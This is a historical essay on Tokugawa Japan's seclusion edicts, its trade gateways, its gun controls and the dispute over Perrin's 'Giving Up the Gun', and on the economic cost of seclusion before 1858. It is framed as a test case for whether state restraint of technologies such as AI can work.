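# Tokugawa Japan's seclusion as a precedent for state-enforced technological restraint

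## What were the closed-country edicts, and how closed was Japan?

Sakoku, "closed country", is the later name for the restrictions on foreign contact that Japan's military government, the Tokugawa shogunate, imposed in the 1630s and kept until the 1850s. Japanese subjects could not sail abroad, the Dutch were the only Europeans allowed to trade, and foreign commerce ran through a few supervised channels. Writers on technology cite the period for opposite purposes. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists "a 250-year Tokugawa Shogunate firearms ban" among historical cases that should make people less pessimistic about restraining artificial intelligence. Others point to the American warships that arrived in 1853 and treat the period as a warning against standing still while rivals advance. Assessing either argument requires knowing what the shogunate actually closed.

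### A truce among warlords

For more than a century before 1600, Japan had no effective central government, and regional lords, the daimyo, fought each other for land. Portuguese traders who reached the far south in 1543 brought the matchlock, a gun fired by a burning cord, and Japanese armies quickly adopted it. Three successive warlords, Oda Nobunaga, Toyotomi Hideyoshi and Tokugawa Ieyasu, then unified the country by force. Hideyoshi spent his last years on an invasion of Korea that had stalled by the time he died in 1598. Ieyasu defeated his rivals at Sekigahara in 1600, and in 1603 he became shogun, the military ruler who governed in the emperor's name.

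*A History of Japan, 1582–1941* (Cullen 2003) calls the result a compromise. Ieyasu did not press his victory. The lords kept their territories, or domains, and the lords of the larger ones governed much as they liked. The shogunate collected no national tax but held authority over foreign policy. Some of the big domains of the south and west had been independent before 1600, and the shogun could not risk alienating their lords. These domains also lay closest to the sea routes from China and Southeast Asia. A lord who grew rich on foreign trade or found a foreign ally might restart the civil war.

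Conrad Totman writes in the Association for Asian Studies' *Japan and the World, 1450-1770* that by 1585 the Portuguese controlled and had fortified the port of Nagasaki, and their missionaries were courting lords who could press their followers to convert. Hideyoshi seized the port in 1587 and tried to stop the preaching while keeping the trade. The Tokugawa also wanted trade without missionaries, but did not achieve it until 1639.

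### The orders of 1633 to 1639

Much of the closing came before the closed-country edicts. The shogunate ordered missionaries out of the whole country in 1613, restricted European traders to Nagasaki and the nearby island of Hirado in 1616, and expelled the Spanish in 1624. The English had left in 1623 because they were making too little money. Vaporis (2012), in *Regulating Foreign Relations*, counts five further documents between 1633 and 1639, all from the senior councillors of the third shogun, Tokugawa Iemitsu, to the magistrates who governed Nagasaki for him. These documents had no title, and historians much later called them the closed-country edicts.

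The 1633 order banned overseas travel without a special licence and barred Japanese who had spent more than five years abroad from returning, as SamuraiWiki's *1633* records. The penalty for leaving illegally was already death. The 1634 order largely repeated these terms.

In 1635 the shogunate abolished the licence for overseas voyages. Oregon State University's *Japan Encounters the West, 1587-1635* dates that year's edict to 12 July. In Vaporis's translation, the edict has seventeen articles, which fall into three groups of very unequal length.

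Three articles deal with travel. No Japanese ship may leave for a foreign country. Anyone who goes abroad in secret is to be executed, and the magistrates are to impound the ship and arrest its owner. Anyone who returns after living abroad is also to be executed, with no five-year allowance, so the Japanese merchants then settled in Southeast Asian ports could never lawfully come back.

Five articles deal with Christianity. The magistrates must investigate any place where people practise it, search every incoming ship for believers, and may jail "southern barbarians" (the Japanese term for the Portuguese and Spanish) who preach. Anyone who informs on a high-ranking priest receives a hundred pieces of silver.

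The other nine articles regulate commerce in fussy detail. No single city may buy up a whole cargo. Samurai, the warrior class, may not buy foreign goods directly from Chinese merchants in Nagasaki. Once the parties have fixed a price for raw silk, the five licensed trading cities take their shares, and buyers have twenty days to pay. Foreign ships must leave by the twentieth day of the ninth month, though latecomers get fifty days from arrival. Ships at Hirado may not sell silk until a price has been fixed in Nagasaki. A government that meant to end foreign trade would not have needed these rules. No article concerns guns, machines or foreign techniques.

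The 1636 order barred any child of a southern barbarian from remaining in Japan, according to Charles Boxer's translation, reproduced in the University of Pittsburgh's *Text of the Sakoku (Closed Country) Edict of June 1636*. The order said that Japanese who had adopted such children deserved death but would instead be deported with them. Deportees who returned or even sent a letter would be executed if caught, and their relatives would be punished. The order also raised the reward for a priest to 200 or 300 pieces of silver.

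The last order, in 1639, banned Portuguese ships on the ground that the Portuguese had kept smuggling in priests and sending gifts to Christians in hiding. If a ship came anyway, officials were to destroy it and behead everyone aboard. Chinese and Dutch captains received copies, with a warning that a whole crew would be held responsible for any priest it carried. When the Portuguese at Macau sent an embassy in 1640 to ask for the trade back, officials burned the ship and executed 61 people.

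### Motives and enforcement

Religion is the obvious motive for the edicts. Most accounts centre on the Shimabara uprising, which explains the order of 1639 well enough but not the ban on travel, issued two years before the fighting began. From late 1637 into 1638, as many as 40,000 peasants, most of them Christian, rebelled on the Shimabara peninsula and the Amakusa islands, a short distance from Nagasaki. The shogunate crushed them with troops from the domains and some help from the Dutch, blamed the missionaries, and expelled the Portuguese the following year.

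Control of the lords explains the earlier orders at least as well. Vaporis argues that the shogunate wanted foreign trade in its own hands, partly so that hostile lords could not use it to buy guns. The timing supports him. In 1635, the year of the travel ban, Iemitsu formally required the lords outside the Tokugawa's own following to spend alternate years in the shogunate's capital, Edo (now Tokyo). Their wives and families lived there permanently, and World History Encyclopedia describes them as more or less hostages. The shogunate also wanted to stay out of foreign wars, and Japanese ships and settlers in Southeast Asia could draw it into conflicts it could not control.

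None of these motives required giving up the trade, and the shogunate took care to keep it. Vaporis notes that the shogunate acted against the Portuguese only after the Dutch had assured it that they could replace the lost trade. The Dutch were Protestants, at odds with Portugal and Spain, and had no interest in converting anyone.

The Dutch could stay only under tight restrictions. In 1640 the shogunate ordered them to demolish their post at Hirado, on the pretext that a warehouse bore a date from the Christian era. In 1641 it moved them to Dejima, an artificial island in Nagasaki harbour that it had built to hold the Portuguese. The National Diet Library's *Dutch Factory on Deshima* describes an island of about 15,000 square metres, with one stone bridge to the shore and ten to fifteen Dutch residents. They could not leave freely, and few Japanese could visit.

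Enforcement relied on informers, the punishment of relatives, and tests in which suspects had to tread on a Christian image. It also relied on information from foreigners. Far Outliers' *Order Read to the Dutch at Edo Castle, 1677* (2004) includes a translation of an order that required the Dutch to report anything they heard about the Christian sect and to stay away from the Portuguese if they wanted to keep coming to Japan. From 1644, each arriving Dutch ship had to supply a report on events abroad, which interpreters translated and sent to Edo. The shogunate wanted warning of priests and enemy fleets, but the reports also gave it two centuries of news about Europe.

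### The four gateways

Foreign contact extended beyond Dejima, a single compound in the port of Nagasaki. Arano's *Foreign Relations in Early Modern Japan* describes four gateways: Nagasaki, under the shogunate's own magistrates, and three domains that each held a monopoly on one partner. Tsushima dealt with Korea, Satsuma with the Ryukyu kingdom (now Okinawa), and Matsumae with the Ainu people of Ezo, the northern lands that include most of modern Hokkaido. The shogunate treated these monopolies as a kind of fief, which the lords earned by managing foreigners on its behalf, and it sometimes reprimanded them when trade languished.

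The Chinese mattered more than the Dutch at Nagasaki. Arano puts Dutch trade at about a third of the Chinese volume. After China's Qing government relaxed its coastal restrictions in 1684, the number of junks rose from between twenty and thirty a year to more than a hundred. The shogunate responded with quotas and, in 1689, a walled compound for the Chinese. Cullen (2017), in *The Nagasaki Trade of the Tokugawa Era*, gives its size as 229 by 133 metres, with four watch towers, and says that over two thousand people stayed there each year in poor conditions.

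Silk made up roughly 70 percent of the value of seventeenth-century imports, and Japan paid for it in silver, gold and later copper. Cullen finds that this trade kept growing for decades after the edicts and peaked in 1661. It then shrank because metal ran short. The statesman Arai Hakuseki, quoted by the economic historian Honjo, estimated that a century of foreign trade had drained Japan of a quarter of its gold and three quarters of its silver, and in 1715 he limited imports to what the country could spare for export. The Dutch had sent about seven ships a year in the decades after 1641 and could now send two. Meanwhile, Japanese growers and weavers learned to produce the silk, sugar and ginseng that merchants had once imported.

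Tsushima's trade ran through a Japanese station at Busan, on the Korean coast, where more than 500 Japanese lived at any one time despite the travel ban. The domain exported up to 3,000 kan of silver (about eleven tonnes) in the best years and imported Chinese silk and Korean ginseng. The shogunate valued the ginseng enough that in 1711 it let the domain mint special ingots of 80 percent silver for Korea, according to SamuraiWiki's *Tsushima han*. Korea also sent twelve diplomatic missions to the shogunate between 1607 and 1811. By 1770, trade on this route had nearly stopped.

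Satsuma had invaded Ryukyu in 1609 but left its king in place. *A New Interpretation of the Bakufu's Refusal to Open the Ryukyus* explains that the islands were useful because of their close relations with China, which a kingdom with some autonomy could maintain. Chinese goods, and later black sugar, reached Japan by this route. The shogunate set limits on the trade, but according to Cullen, Satsuma never observed them and the shogunate could not enforce them. Matsumae's trade mattered to the rest of Japan mainly for its herring, which farmers used as fertiliser. Arano points out that this trade exploited the Ainu, as the sugar trade exploited the southern islanders.

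### The argument over the word

The edicts date from the 1630s, but the word sakoku ("closed country") first appeared in 1801, when Shizuki Tadao, an interpreter of Dutch at Nagasaki, translated part of a history of Japan by Engelbert Kaempfer, a German physician who had served on Dejima in the 1690s. A history in the Nippon Foundation's online library confirms the date and adds that the shogunate's chief councillor, Matsudaira Sadanobu, used different terms when the Russian envoy Adam Laxman asked for trade in the 1790s. He replied that Japan had "communication" with Korea and Ryukyu, and "commerce" with the Chinese and the Dutch.

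From the 1970s, historians built on such evidence to dispute the older view that Japan had blindly isolated itself. Toby (1977), in *Reopening the Question of Sakoku*, treated diplomacy as one of the ways the shogunate legitimized its rule, which is hard to reconcile with a regime that had cut itself off from the world. In a later book he argued that Sadanobu had in effect invented a tradition. Only the Dutch and Chinese had traded at Nagasaki for a century and a half, and Sadanobu presented that fact as an "ancestral law" to justify refusing the Russians.

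Arano went further and proposed dropping the word. He prefers kaikin ("maritime restrictions"), a term the Japanese took from Chinese law, because China and Korea controlled their coasts in comparable ways. He also points out that almost all the supposed edicts were instructions to the Nagasaki magistrates. On his reading, the travel ban covered only the waters those magistrates oversaw, towards Southeast Asia, so the Japanese living at Busan were not breaking it.

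That last argument may be weaker than it seems. The Yamaguchi Prefectural Archives' *貿易の振興から鎖国へ* ("From promoting trade to seclusion") describes a set of 24 shogunal orders that survives in the papers of the Mōri family, lords of a large western domain. The set includes the 1639 ban on Portuguese ships, so at least one of the five orders reached a lord with no part in running Nagasaki.

Other historians have defended the old label more directly. Boxer, in *Sakoku, or the Closed Country*, thought it "much more accurate than most historical labels". Yanai (1968), in *寛永鎖国についての一考察*, a study of the closure of the 1630s, conceded that specialists in domestic history were playing it down, but replied that cutting off a century of varied exchange was plainly extraordinary from the standpoint of international relations. Cullen rejects the picture of blind isolation, but still finds the four gateways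 "somewhat optimistic" as a description of foreign trade. He thinks that historians have overstated the Tsushima figures, and that trade with Ezo, where no frontier existed, was really domestic. On the question of invented tradition, Iwasaki, in *松平定信と「鎖国」* ("Matsudaira Sadanobu and 'seclusion'"), finds that the 1793 reply to Laxman largely followed existing policy. The reply was new in offering Nagasaki as a place where other foreigners might come and negotiate, which if anything left Japan slightly open.

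Much of this disagreement depends on what is measured. The revisers have the better case on goods and on the shogunate's intentions, since trade grew for a generation after the edicts and officials worked to protect it. The older view holds up well on the movement of people. For more than two hundred years, Japanese subjects could not lawfully go abroad and return, except to Busan, Ryukyu and Ezo, and no Europeans except a handful on Dejima could settle and teach. NL Expo 2025 (2025), in the text for an exhibition at Osaka Castle, still calls the Netherlands Japan's "sole window to the West". That is fair as a description of direct contact, though it overstates the importance of the Dutch to Japanese trade. Direct contact matters a good deal for technology, since a shipwright or a gunfounder learns mostly by working beside someone who already knows the craft.

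### Books and Dutch learning

Japan could still get books. In 1630 the shogunate banned the import of Chinese works by the Jesuits in Beijing and others that touched on Christianity. The ban was aimed at doctrine, but it also covered the Jesuits' Chinese books on astronomy and mathematics. In 1720 the eighth shogun, Tokugawa Yoshimune, who wanted a more accurate calendar, admitted books that did not actually preach the religion.

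Dutch learning, or rangaku, was the study of Western science and technology through Dutch books and traders. It grew up around the interpreters, who came from some thirty or more families that inherited the post. After 1641 they worked for the shogunate instead of the Dutch, and Cullen dates their first private translations of medical and technical texts to the 1650s. According to a National Diet Library chronology, the head of the Dutch post gave the shogun a European herbal in 1659. The Dutch also had to travel to Edo to thank the shogun for their trade. They made the trip 166 times, and scholars and lords came to their inn there to question them. For a long time, only a few people studied Dutch learning, as a hobby. Arano dates the first significant Dutch influence on Japanese culture only to the turn of the nineteenth century.

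The best-known product of Dutch learning shows how slowly knowledge spread through this channel. In 1771 the physicians Sugita Genpaku and Maeno Ryōtaku watched the dissection of an executed criminal in Edo with a Dutch anatomy book in hand, a 1734 translation of tables by the German Johann Adam Kulmus. The plates matched the body, unlike the Chinese-derived anatomy they had studied. They translated the book with a few friends, though only Maeno knew any Dutch to speak of and they had no proper dictionary, and published it in 1774 as *Kaitai shinsho*, the "New Book of Anatomy". The forty-year delay after the Dutch edition came from the language, which hardly anyone outside Nagasaki could read, rather than from a ban on anatomy.

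## Did the shogunate hold back technology, and did Japan give up the gun?

The closed-country edicts regulated travellers, priests and silk. The shogunate restricted some technologies through other laws, usually aimed at the lords. Writers on the subject single out three restrictions: a limit on the size of ships, a rule of 1721 against novel goods, and the control of gun-making. The gun story is by far the best known, largely because of one short American book that historians of Japan have disputed since the 1980s.

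### Large ships and novel goods

The ship limit was part of the code for the warrior houses, which the shogunate reissued to the lords under each new shogun. The 1635 version forbade building ships that could carry more than 500 koku, or about 90 cubic metres of cargo (a koku is a measure of rice of about 180 litres). The shogunate had already confiscated ships above that size from the lords of western Japan in 1609. The USC US-China Institute dates the start of the policy to 1605 and treats the limit as a ban on oceangoing vessels.

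That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the licensed merchant voyages to Southeast Asia, which continued until 1635. The code's other clauses suggest a narrower purpose, because they barred lords from forming alliances, arranging marriages privately, and enlarging or redesigning their castles without permission. A large ship could land troops near Edo or Osaka, and the shogunate distrusted the western lords most. In 1638 it exempted merchant vessels from the size limit, and coastal shippers later relied on freighters of a thousand koku or more. The travel ban did far more than the size limit to end the building of oceangoing ships, because it left shipwrights with no lawful customers for them. The shogunate repealed the limit in 1853, within months of the American squadron's arrival, when it wanted the lords to build warships.

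The 1721 rule looks more like a ban on invention. The government of Tokugawa Yoshimune forbade craftsmen and merchants to devise new kinds of clothing, utensils, books and sweets, though anyone with a compelling reason to make something new could ask the authorities for permission. Yoshimune was trying to curb spending on such luxuries by townspeople and samurai while he repaired the shogunate's finances. He had no general objection to new knowledge, since he had relaxed the ban on foreign books the year before.

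It is doubtful that the rule slowed anything down. The shogunate directly controlled only about 15 percent of Japan by farm output, according to Works in Progress' *Samurai city* (2026), and it often had to repeat laws that people had ignored.

### Perrin's account

Noel Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese took up the gun very quickly, then went back to the sword and stayed with it for more than two hundred years.

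The first half of the story, that Japan took up the gun quickly and widely, is sound. An essay in the Nippon Foundation's library describes how the lord of Tanegashima, the island where the Portuguese landed in 1543, bought their guns and had his men copy them. They could not make the screw that closed the breech until the following year, when visiting foreigners taught one of them how. By 1545 smiths in three places on the mainland were producing guns. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, estimates that gunners made up about 30 percent of the Japanese forces in the Korean war of the 1590s. The lord of Sendai fielded 100 gunners in an army of 250 in 1592, and 1,200 in an army of fewer than 2,700 in 1600.

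Perrin then described how the shogunate slowly restricted the supply of guns. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a newsletter post by lupusyonderboy, summarises his account. In 1607 the shogunate ordered makers of guns and powder to move to Nagahama, a town in central Japan, and to get government approval for every order. A Commissioner of Guns approved almost nothing except the shogun's own orders. The smiths received a salary whether they worked or not, which kept them obedient, but the pay was low and many turned to making swords. In 1673 the shogunate had a standing order for 53 large matchlocks one year and 334 small ones the next. For most of the eighteenth century the figures were 35 and 250.

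(Galindo García gives nearly the same numbers as totals for whole periods, with 53 large and 334 small guns made between 1625 and 1673. That would mean about eight guns a year from more than forty families of smiths, so the version with yearly orders is easier to believe.)

Perrin's explanation was partly cultural. The Nippon Foundation essay lists three reasons he gave: the Japanese wanted to restore a code of ethics that the gun had damaged; foreigners already thought the country too strong to invade, so it could neglect its guns; and the Japanese despised Western culture, which they associated with guns, Christianity and commerce. He also stressed the samurai's attachment to their swords and their dislike of a weapon that let a peasant kill a gentleman. As evidence that the Japanese had given up guns, he quoted John Rodgers, an American naval officer who visited Tanegashima in 1855 and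 wrote that its people "seemed scarcely to know the use of firearms".

Perrin did not say that the shogunate outlawed guns. Kirkus Reviews (1979) described his book as the story of how guns were in effect abolished "without ever being officially proscribed". Later writers who refer to a Tokugawa firearms ban go further than he did. He concluded that people can control technology, and he offered the case as encouragement to those trying to control nuclear weapons. The reviewer in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine (*A Giant Step Back*, 1979) enjoyed the book but doubted that an oddity from a closed feudal society during a long peace could prove so much.

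### Guns in the villages

Japanese historians rejected the book on factual grounds. Enomoto (2018) sets out their case for English readers in *Giving Up the Gun?*, drawing mainly on the archival work of Hisashi Fujiki and Kouichi Takei. Peasants kept guns throughout the period, and in some places they had more than the samurai did.

Popular accounts usually start the disarmament in 1588, when Hideyoshi ordered his "sword hunt". The order's first article required peasants to hand over swords, bows, spears and guns, but the second mentioned only swords and short swords. Fujiki found that officials mostly acted on the second. Galindo García cites one list of confiscations from Kaga province, which has 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords, 160 spears and no guns. Hideyoshi wanted people to be able to tell samurai from peasants by what they wore at their belts, and guns kept in farmhouses did not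 interfere with that.

The gun counts that Enomoto collects are hard to reconcile with the claim that Japan gave up the gun. The lord of Kumamoto surveyed several major parts of his domain and found that villagers had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain, in the far south, had 436 hunting guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. After the Shimabara uprising, the lord of Karatsu took 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his territory. The shogunate then dismissed him for failing to prevent the revolt, and in 1639 his successor gave the guns back. The shogunate let this pass, which suggests that it was willing to tolerate guns in peasants' hands.

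These figures come from particular places, some of them mountain districts with plenty of game, and can't be added up to a national total. Galindo García repeats an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns for the whole country. That estimate is based on the size of the samurai population, so it may miss a great many village guns.

Most villagers wanted a gun because boar and deer ate their crops. The historian David Howell, on whom Galindo García relies, argues that for much of the period people thought of these guns as farm tools. The shogunate worried that masterless samurai and bandits might get hold of unregistered weapons. In 1657 and 1661 it limited guns in the region around Edo to hunting and crop protection, and required licences for hunters. In the 1680s the fifth shogun, Tsunayoshi, extended the controls to the rest of the country. If farmers held a gun only to scare animals, officials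 encouraged them to fire it without a ball.

Villages handled much of the daily control of guns. They kept track of who held which gun, reported repairs to the domain and sealed guns that had gone out of use. Enomoto mentions a man who asked to keep his gun for another year. The village judged him selfish and gave the gun to somebody more trustworthy.

Registration could also lead to confiscation, a point that gets little attention in the case against Perrin. Galindo García breaks down an inspection of 1,040 guns in Matsumoto. Officials accepted 439 for scaring animals, 87 for hunting and 14 for self-defence, and confiscated the other 500. This is probably the survey behind Enomoto's figure for 1687, which historians now cite to show how many guns villagers had. If so, villagers there lost nearly half their guns that year.

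Perrin was closer to the truth about fighting. A shogunal order of 1610 forbade peasants to use bows, spears or guns in quarrels over land and water, and threatened to wipe out any village that disobeyed. Peasants who rose against their lord sometimes brought guns, but they fired them as signals. Lords generally did not shoot at protesters, partly because the shogunate forbade it and partly because a lord who did so would lose his standing with the people he governed. Enomoto describes this as an informal agreement between the two sides. The Shimabara uprising was one of the few cases in which both used guns to kill. The restraint weakened in the nineteenth century, as landless outlaws acquired guns and villages formed armed patrols against them.

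The shogunate, then, did not ban guns. It registered them, sometimes confiscated them, and largely succeeded in keeping them out of quarrels.

### Guns as a samurai art

The evidence also weighs against the idea that samurai despised the gun. Lauro (2012), in *Displaying authority*, a thesis on Tokugawa ceremony, finds that gun-making continued and that the shogun's arsenals kept filling. Marksmanship became a recognised martial art, with its own schools and secret teachings. According to Galindo García, eight such schools produced 72 scrolls on gunnery between 1608 and 1621, and from 1620 the shogun's New Year ceremonies included a salvo. In the 1820s Johannes van Overmeer Fischer, a Dutch resident of Dejima, saw the governor of Nagasaki go hunting with so many guns, their match cords lit, that he mistook the hunt for a military inspection.

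*Guns as Status Symbols*, a text from Japan's ministry of land, infrastructure and transport (MLIT), reports that important officials displayed guns in their homes as a sign of rank because guns were rare. Lauro traces the often repeated remark that the Japanese thought guns were "for cowards alone" to a Spanish Jesuit who died in 1570. Japanese armies were then buying guns as fast as they could, so the remark is poor evidence for why they would have stopped.

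Samurai cared more about swords, but they also taught gunnery as an art and paraded their guns in public. So they had not rejected guns on principle, which makes Perrin's cultural reasons much less convincing.

### Guns that stopped changing

The number of guns in a village is little guide to their quality. A domain could have thousands of guns, all built to a design that had changed little in generations. Perrin's account is much stronger on the quality of guns than on their number.

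The matchlock remained the standard Japanese gun for about three centuries. European armies switched to the flintlock, which strikes flint against steel to make a spark, so soldiers no longer had to keep a cord burning. Japanese officials knew about the flintlock. Galindo García says that flintlocks had reached Japan by 1643 and that a Dutch captain presented one to Yoshimune in 1721, but they remained only diplomatic gifts and objects of study.

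Smiths kept improving the matchlock. At Kunitomo, a gun-making centre in the Nagahama area, they gradually made barrels narrower and lighter and introduced screws into the locks, according to MLIT. The old mechanism may also have had a practical advantage, because a flintlock's hammer snaps forward and jolts the gun just before it fires, which can spoil the aim. That might explain why hunters and target shooters kept their matchlocks, but it is less convincing for an army, which has to fire quickly and in the rain.

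Neither farmers nor samurai had much use for a new gun design. Farmers usually inherited a gun along with its licence and kept it until it wore out, and samurai who bought a gun for ceremony paid for decoration.

### Peace or policy

Conrad Totman, a historian of Japan, wrote in a review of Perrin's book that "Guns went out of style because war ended" (quoted by lupusyonderboy). Peter Lorge, a military historian, agrees that peace made the gun irrelevant. In *Japan and the wars of unification*, Lorge (2012) argues that political and social change had allowed armies to use guns effectively in the first place, and that Hideyoshi and Ieyasu then took society in the opposite direction from the one the technology seemed to favour. Alexander Astroth, also quoted by lupusyonderboy, defends Perrin. He says that the shogunate deliberately ended gun manufacture and innovation, mainly to keep guns from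 the lords, and then had no need to make many for itself.

Engelsberg Ideas' *Inventing the Samurai* notes that the production of arms and armour in general declined after Shimabara. This suggests that controls on gunsmiths were not the main cause of the decline in guns, since they would not explain why armourers lost business too. A theory about Europe supports the same conclusion. Historians who write of a "military revolution" there attribute much of the improvement in weapons and armies to competition between states that were often at war, and Japan had no comparable competition at home or abroad after 1638.

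Peace does not explain the production figures, however. According to Galindo García, smiths in Sakai, a merchant city near Osaka and one of the main gun-making centres, could make about 290 guns a year in the 1620s. They made 3,883 in 1653, fifteen years after the last serious fighting, so output had risen more than tenfold during mostly peaceful years. By about 1700 it had collapsed (Galindo García gives about 500 in one passage and under 50 in another). The steepest falls came after the licensing rules of 1657 and 1661 and again after Tsunayoshi extended the controls nationwide, which fits Astroth's account better than Totman's.

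Some of the business that Sakai and Kunitomo lost went to smiths in the provinces. Gunsmiths in Sakai and Kunitomo needed official approval for each gun, and people who could not get a licensed gun bought a hidden one. Astroth's claim that the lords could not obtain guns is also too strong. MLIT reports that the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn the trade, then set up a gun works in his own domain that ran until the nineteenth century.

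Gun output and gun design probably need separate explanations. Regulation shrank the licensed trade and pushed part of it into secrecy. Design stagnated mainly because buyers were unlikely to face an enemy with a better gun, but the controls added to the stagnation. Smiths at Nagahama received a stipend whether or not they made anything, and the shogunate discouraged them from travelling or sharing their methods. Lauro also attributes the decline to a combination of the lack of war, restrictions on weapons and limited contact with foreigners.

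Besides imposing the controls, the shogunate enforced the peace, partly by holding the lords' families in Edo. It therefore removed the reason to improve weapons as well as some of the means.

lupusyonderboy thinks that this rescues the interesting part of Perrin's thesis. A society that lets a weapon lapse because it no longer needs it has still given it up, and nobody would complain if nuclear weapons went the same way. As a hope for disarmament that is reasonable. It is weaker as an example of technological restraint, meaning a decision not to develop or use a technology within reach, because somebody has to have considered the better weapon and turned it down. The nearest thing to such a decision in the story of the gun is the shogunate's response to Dutch flintlocks. Perrin himself wrote that the shogun who received a gift of flintlock pistols in the seventeenth century "was simply not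 interested".

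## What did seclusion cost once other countries industrialised?

Japan's ageing guns went untested for most of the eighteenth century. Cullen notes that, apart from the few ships trading at Nagasaki, Western vessels off Japan appear in the records only in 1771, 1778 and 1792. China was calm, and European traders had turned to India. Seclusion placed little burden on Japan in those conditions, but it became more burdensome and more dangerous after 1800, as Britain and then other countries industrialised and their ships moved into the north Pacific.

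### Warnings, 1808 to 1852

In 1808 the 38-gun British frigate HMS Phaeton entered Nagasaki harbour disguised as a Dutch ship. Britain was at war with Napoleon, who controlled the Netherlands, and the captain hoped to capture Dutch merchantmen. SamuraiWiki's *1808* records that his men seized several Dutchmen and he left after getting supplies and learning that no Dutch ships would come that year. The domains of Saga and Fukuoka were responsible for defending the harbour. According to Samurai Archives' *Phaeton Incident*, their cannon were about a century old, the battery nearest the frigate had only seven, and there were far too few men to work them. The Nagasaki magistrate killed himself, and ten Saga battery commanders spent months under house arrest.

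The shogunate responded in 1825 by ordering people to fire on all Western ships. This extended an 1807 order to coastal officials to fire on Russian ships, issued after Russian raids in the north. In Bob Tadashi Wakabayashi's translation, which Macmillan reproduces in a collection of sources, everyone on hand was to fire on any foreign ship that approached and, "when in doubt, drive the ship away without hesitation". Gunners did not need to worry about hitting a Dutch ship by mistake. In the version in the Japan Society's *No Second Thought Decree*, the stated reasons include the old fear that the English and other Westerners were spreading Christianity.

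An order like this works only against ships that can't shoot back effectively. In 1837 shore batteries fired on the Morrison, an unarmed American merchant ship that was bringing home Japanese castaways. Takano Chōei, a physician trained in Dutch learning, then warned in a pamphlet disguised as an account of a dream that the policy could cause serious trouble with foreign powers, and the shogunate imprisoned him.

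The shogunate reached a similar view after Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42. Reports of the war reached Edo through Nagasaki, and in 1842 the shogunate withdrew the expulsion order and told officials to give foreign ships in distress firewood and water before sending them away. According to Cullen, it rejected a proposal in 1848 to restore the expulsion order. In 1844 the Dutch king, William II, wrote to the shogun, urging him to learn from China's defeat and relax the restrictions. The shogunate refused, citing the same ancestral law that Sadanobu had invoked against the Russians half a century earlier. In 1852 the Dutch told the shogunate that an American expedition was coming.

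The shogunate knew of the danger. It had run a translation office since 1811 and appointed officials for coastal defence in 1845. But it had no national tax to pay for a navy, and it hesitated to let the lords build one.

### Perry and the treaties

Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy reached the mouth of Edo Bay on 8 July 1853 with four warships carrying a little over sixty guns and just under a thousand men. Two of the ships were steamers, which could move up the bay whatever the wind. The shogunate had no steamships and no warship fit for the open sea. Perry's flagship, the Susquehanna, measured about 2,450 tons, while a Japanese coastal freighter of a thousand koku carried about 150 tonnes of rice. Most Japanese shore guns were small and fired solid shot, whereas the Americans had heavy guns that fired exploding shells. Edo had around a million people and got much of its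 food by sea, so Perry could have blockaded it with a few ships, without landing an army.

Perry delivered a letter from the American president and promised to return for an answer. Five weeks after his landing, as McOmie recounts, four Russian warships anchored at Nagasaki with similar demands. The shogunate asked the lords for advice, which was unusual. Tokugawa Nariaki, who headed a branch of the shogun's family, opposed any agreement. In his reply, translated in MIT Visualizing Cultures' *Black Ships & Samurai*, he warned that Christianity would return with the Americans and that Japan would give up its metals for "useless foreign goods like woolens and satin".

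Perry came back with a larger squadron in February 1854. The Treaty of Kanagawa, signed that March, opened the ports of Shimoda and Hakodate to American ships that needed supplies and allowed an American consul, but did not provide for general trade. Cullen regards it as a small concession that followed naturally from the policy of 1842. In 1858, while Britain and France were again at war with China, the consul Townsend Harris negotiated a treaty that conceded much more. It opened further ports to trade, and the Dutch, Russians, British and French obtained similar terms within months.

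Under these treaties, Japan lost two ordinary powers of a state. It could no longer set its own tariffs, because the treaties fixed them. *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* (Bernhofen and Brown, 2005) puts average import duties at 2 to 3.5 percent by 1866, with a maximum of 5 percent. Japan also lost jurisdiction over foreigners from the treaty powers, whose own consuls tried them for crimes committed in Japan. It recovered jurisdiction only in 1899 and full control of tariffs in 1911.

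The Japanese negotiators did manage to confine foreign merchants to designated ports and keep out opium, which China had failed to do. Cullen thinks they handled a weak position well, since they gave little in 1854 and delayed applying the later terms for a decade. They could not have refused altogether. When the domain of Chōshū tried to close the strait of Shimonoseki by force, ships from four Western countries bombarded its batteries in 1864. Quarrels over the treaties and over who would profit from trade helped bring down the shogunate, and in 1868 its opponents formed a new government in the name of the emperor Meiji.

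### What the missing trade was worth

Bernhofen and Brown tried to estimate the value of the foreign goods that Nariaki thought were useless. By the mid-1840s Japan's exports came to about 1.2 cents per person a year, in Mexican silver dollars, so it had almost no foreign trade. In 1860, the first full year of open trade, exports came to 17 cents per person. Economists can rarely observe the same economy with almost no trade and with open trade within a few years.

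Bernhofen and Brown asked how much extra income Japan would have needed in 1851–53 to afford what it could have consumed with free trade. Because nobody can observe the trade Japan would have had in those years, they took the goods it actually imported and exported in 1868–75, scaled the quantities down to allow for economic growth in between, and valued them at 1851–53 prices.

Suppose Japan exports silk that would have sold at home for 100 ryō (a gold coin) before the opening, and uses the proceeds to import cloth that would have cost 130. At the old prices, the cloth is worth 30 ryō more than the silk, so the country gains at most 30 ryō. In general, the gain is at most *p · T*, where *p* is the prices before the opening and *T* is net imports, with exports counted as negative. The gain may be smaller because farmers have to give up other crops to produce more silk, and each additional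 bale may cost more than the last.

The sum came to about 0.22 ryō a head. Estimates of income per head in 1851–53 range from about 2.4 to 4.1 ryō, so the upper limit on the gain ranges from 5.4 to 9.1 percent of income. Bernhofen and Brown conclude that Japan was losing at most 8 to 9 percent of income each year.

Nearly two thirds of that sum comes from muskets and woollens, the cloth Nariaki wanted to keep out. Japan kept no sheep and its gun-making had stagnated, so there were no ordinary domestic prices for either. Bernhofen and Brown instead used the prices of the few bales and guns that came through Nagasaki, which were very high because the goods were so scarce. The largest part of the estimate therefore rests on the least price evidence.

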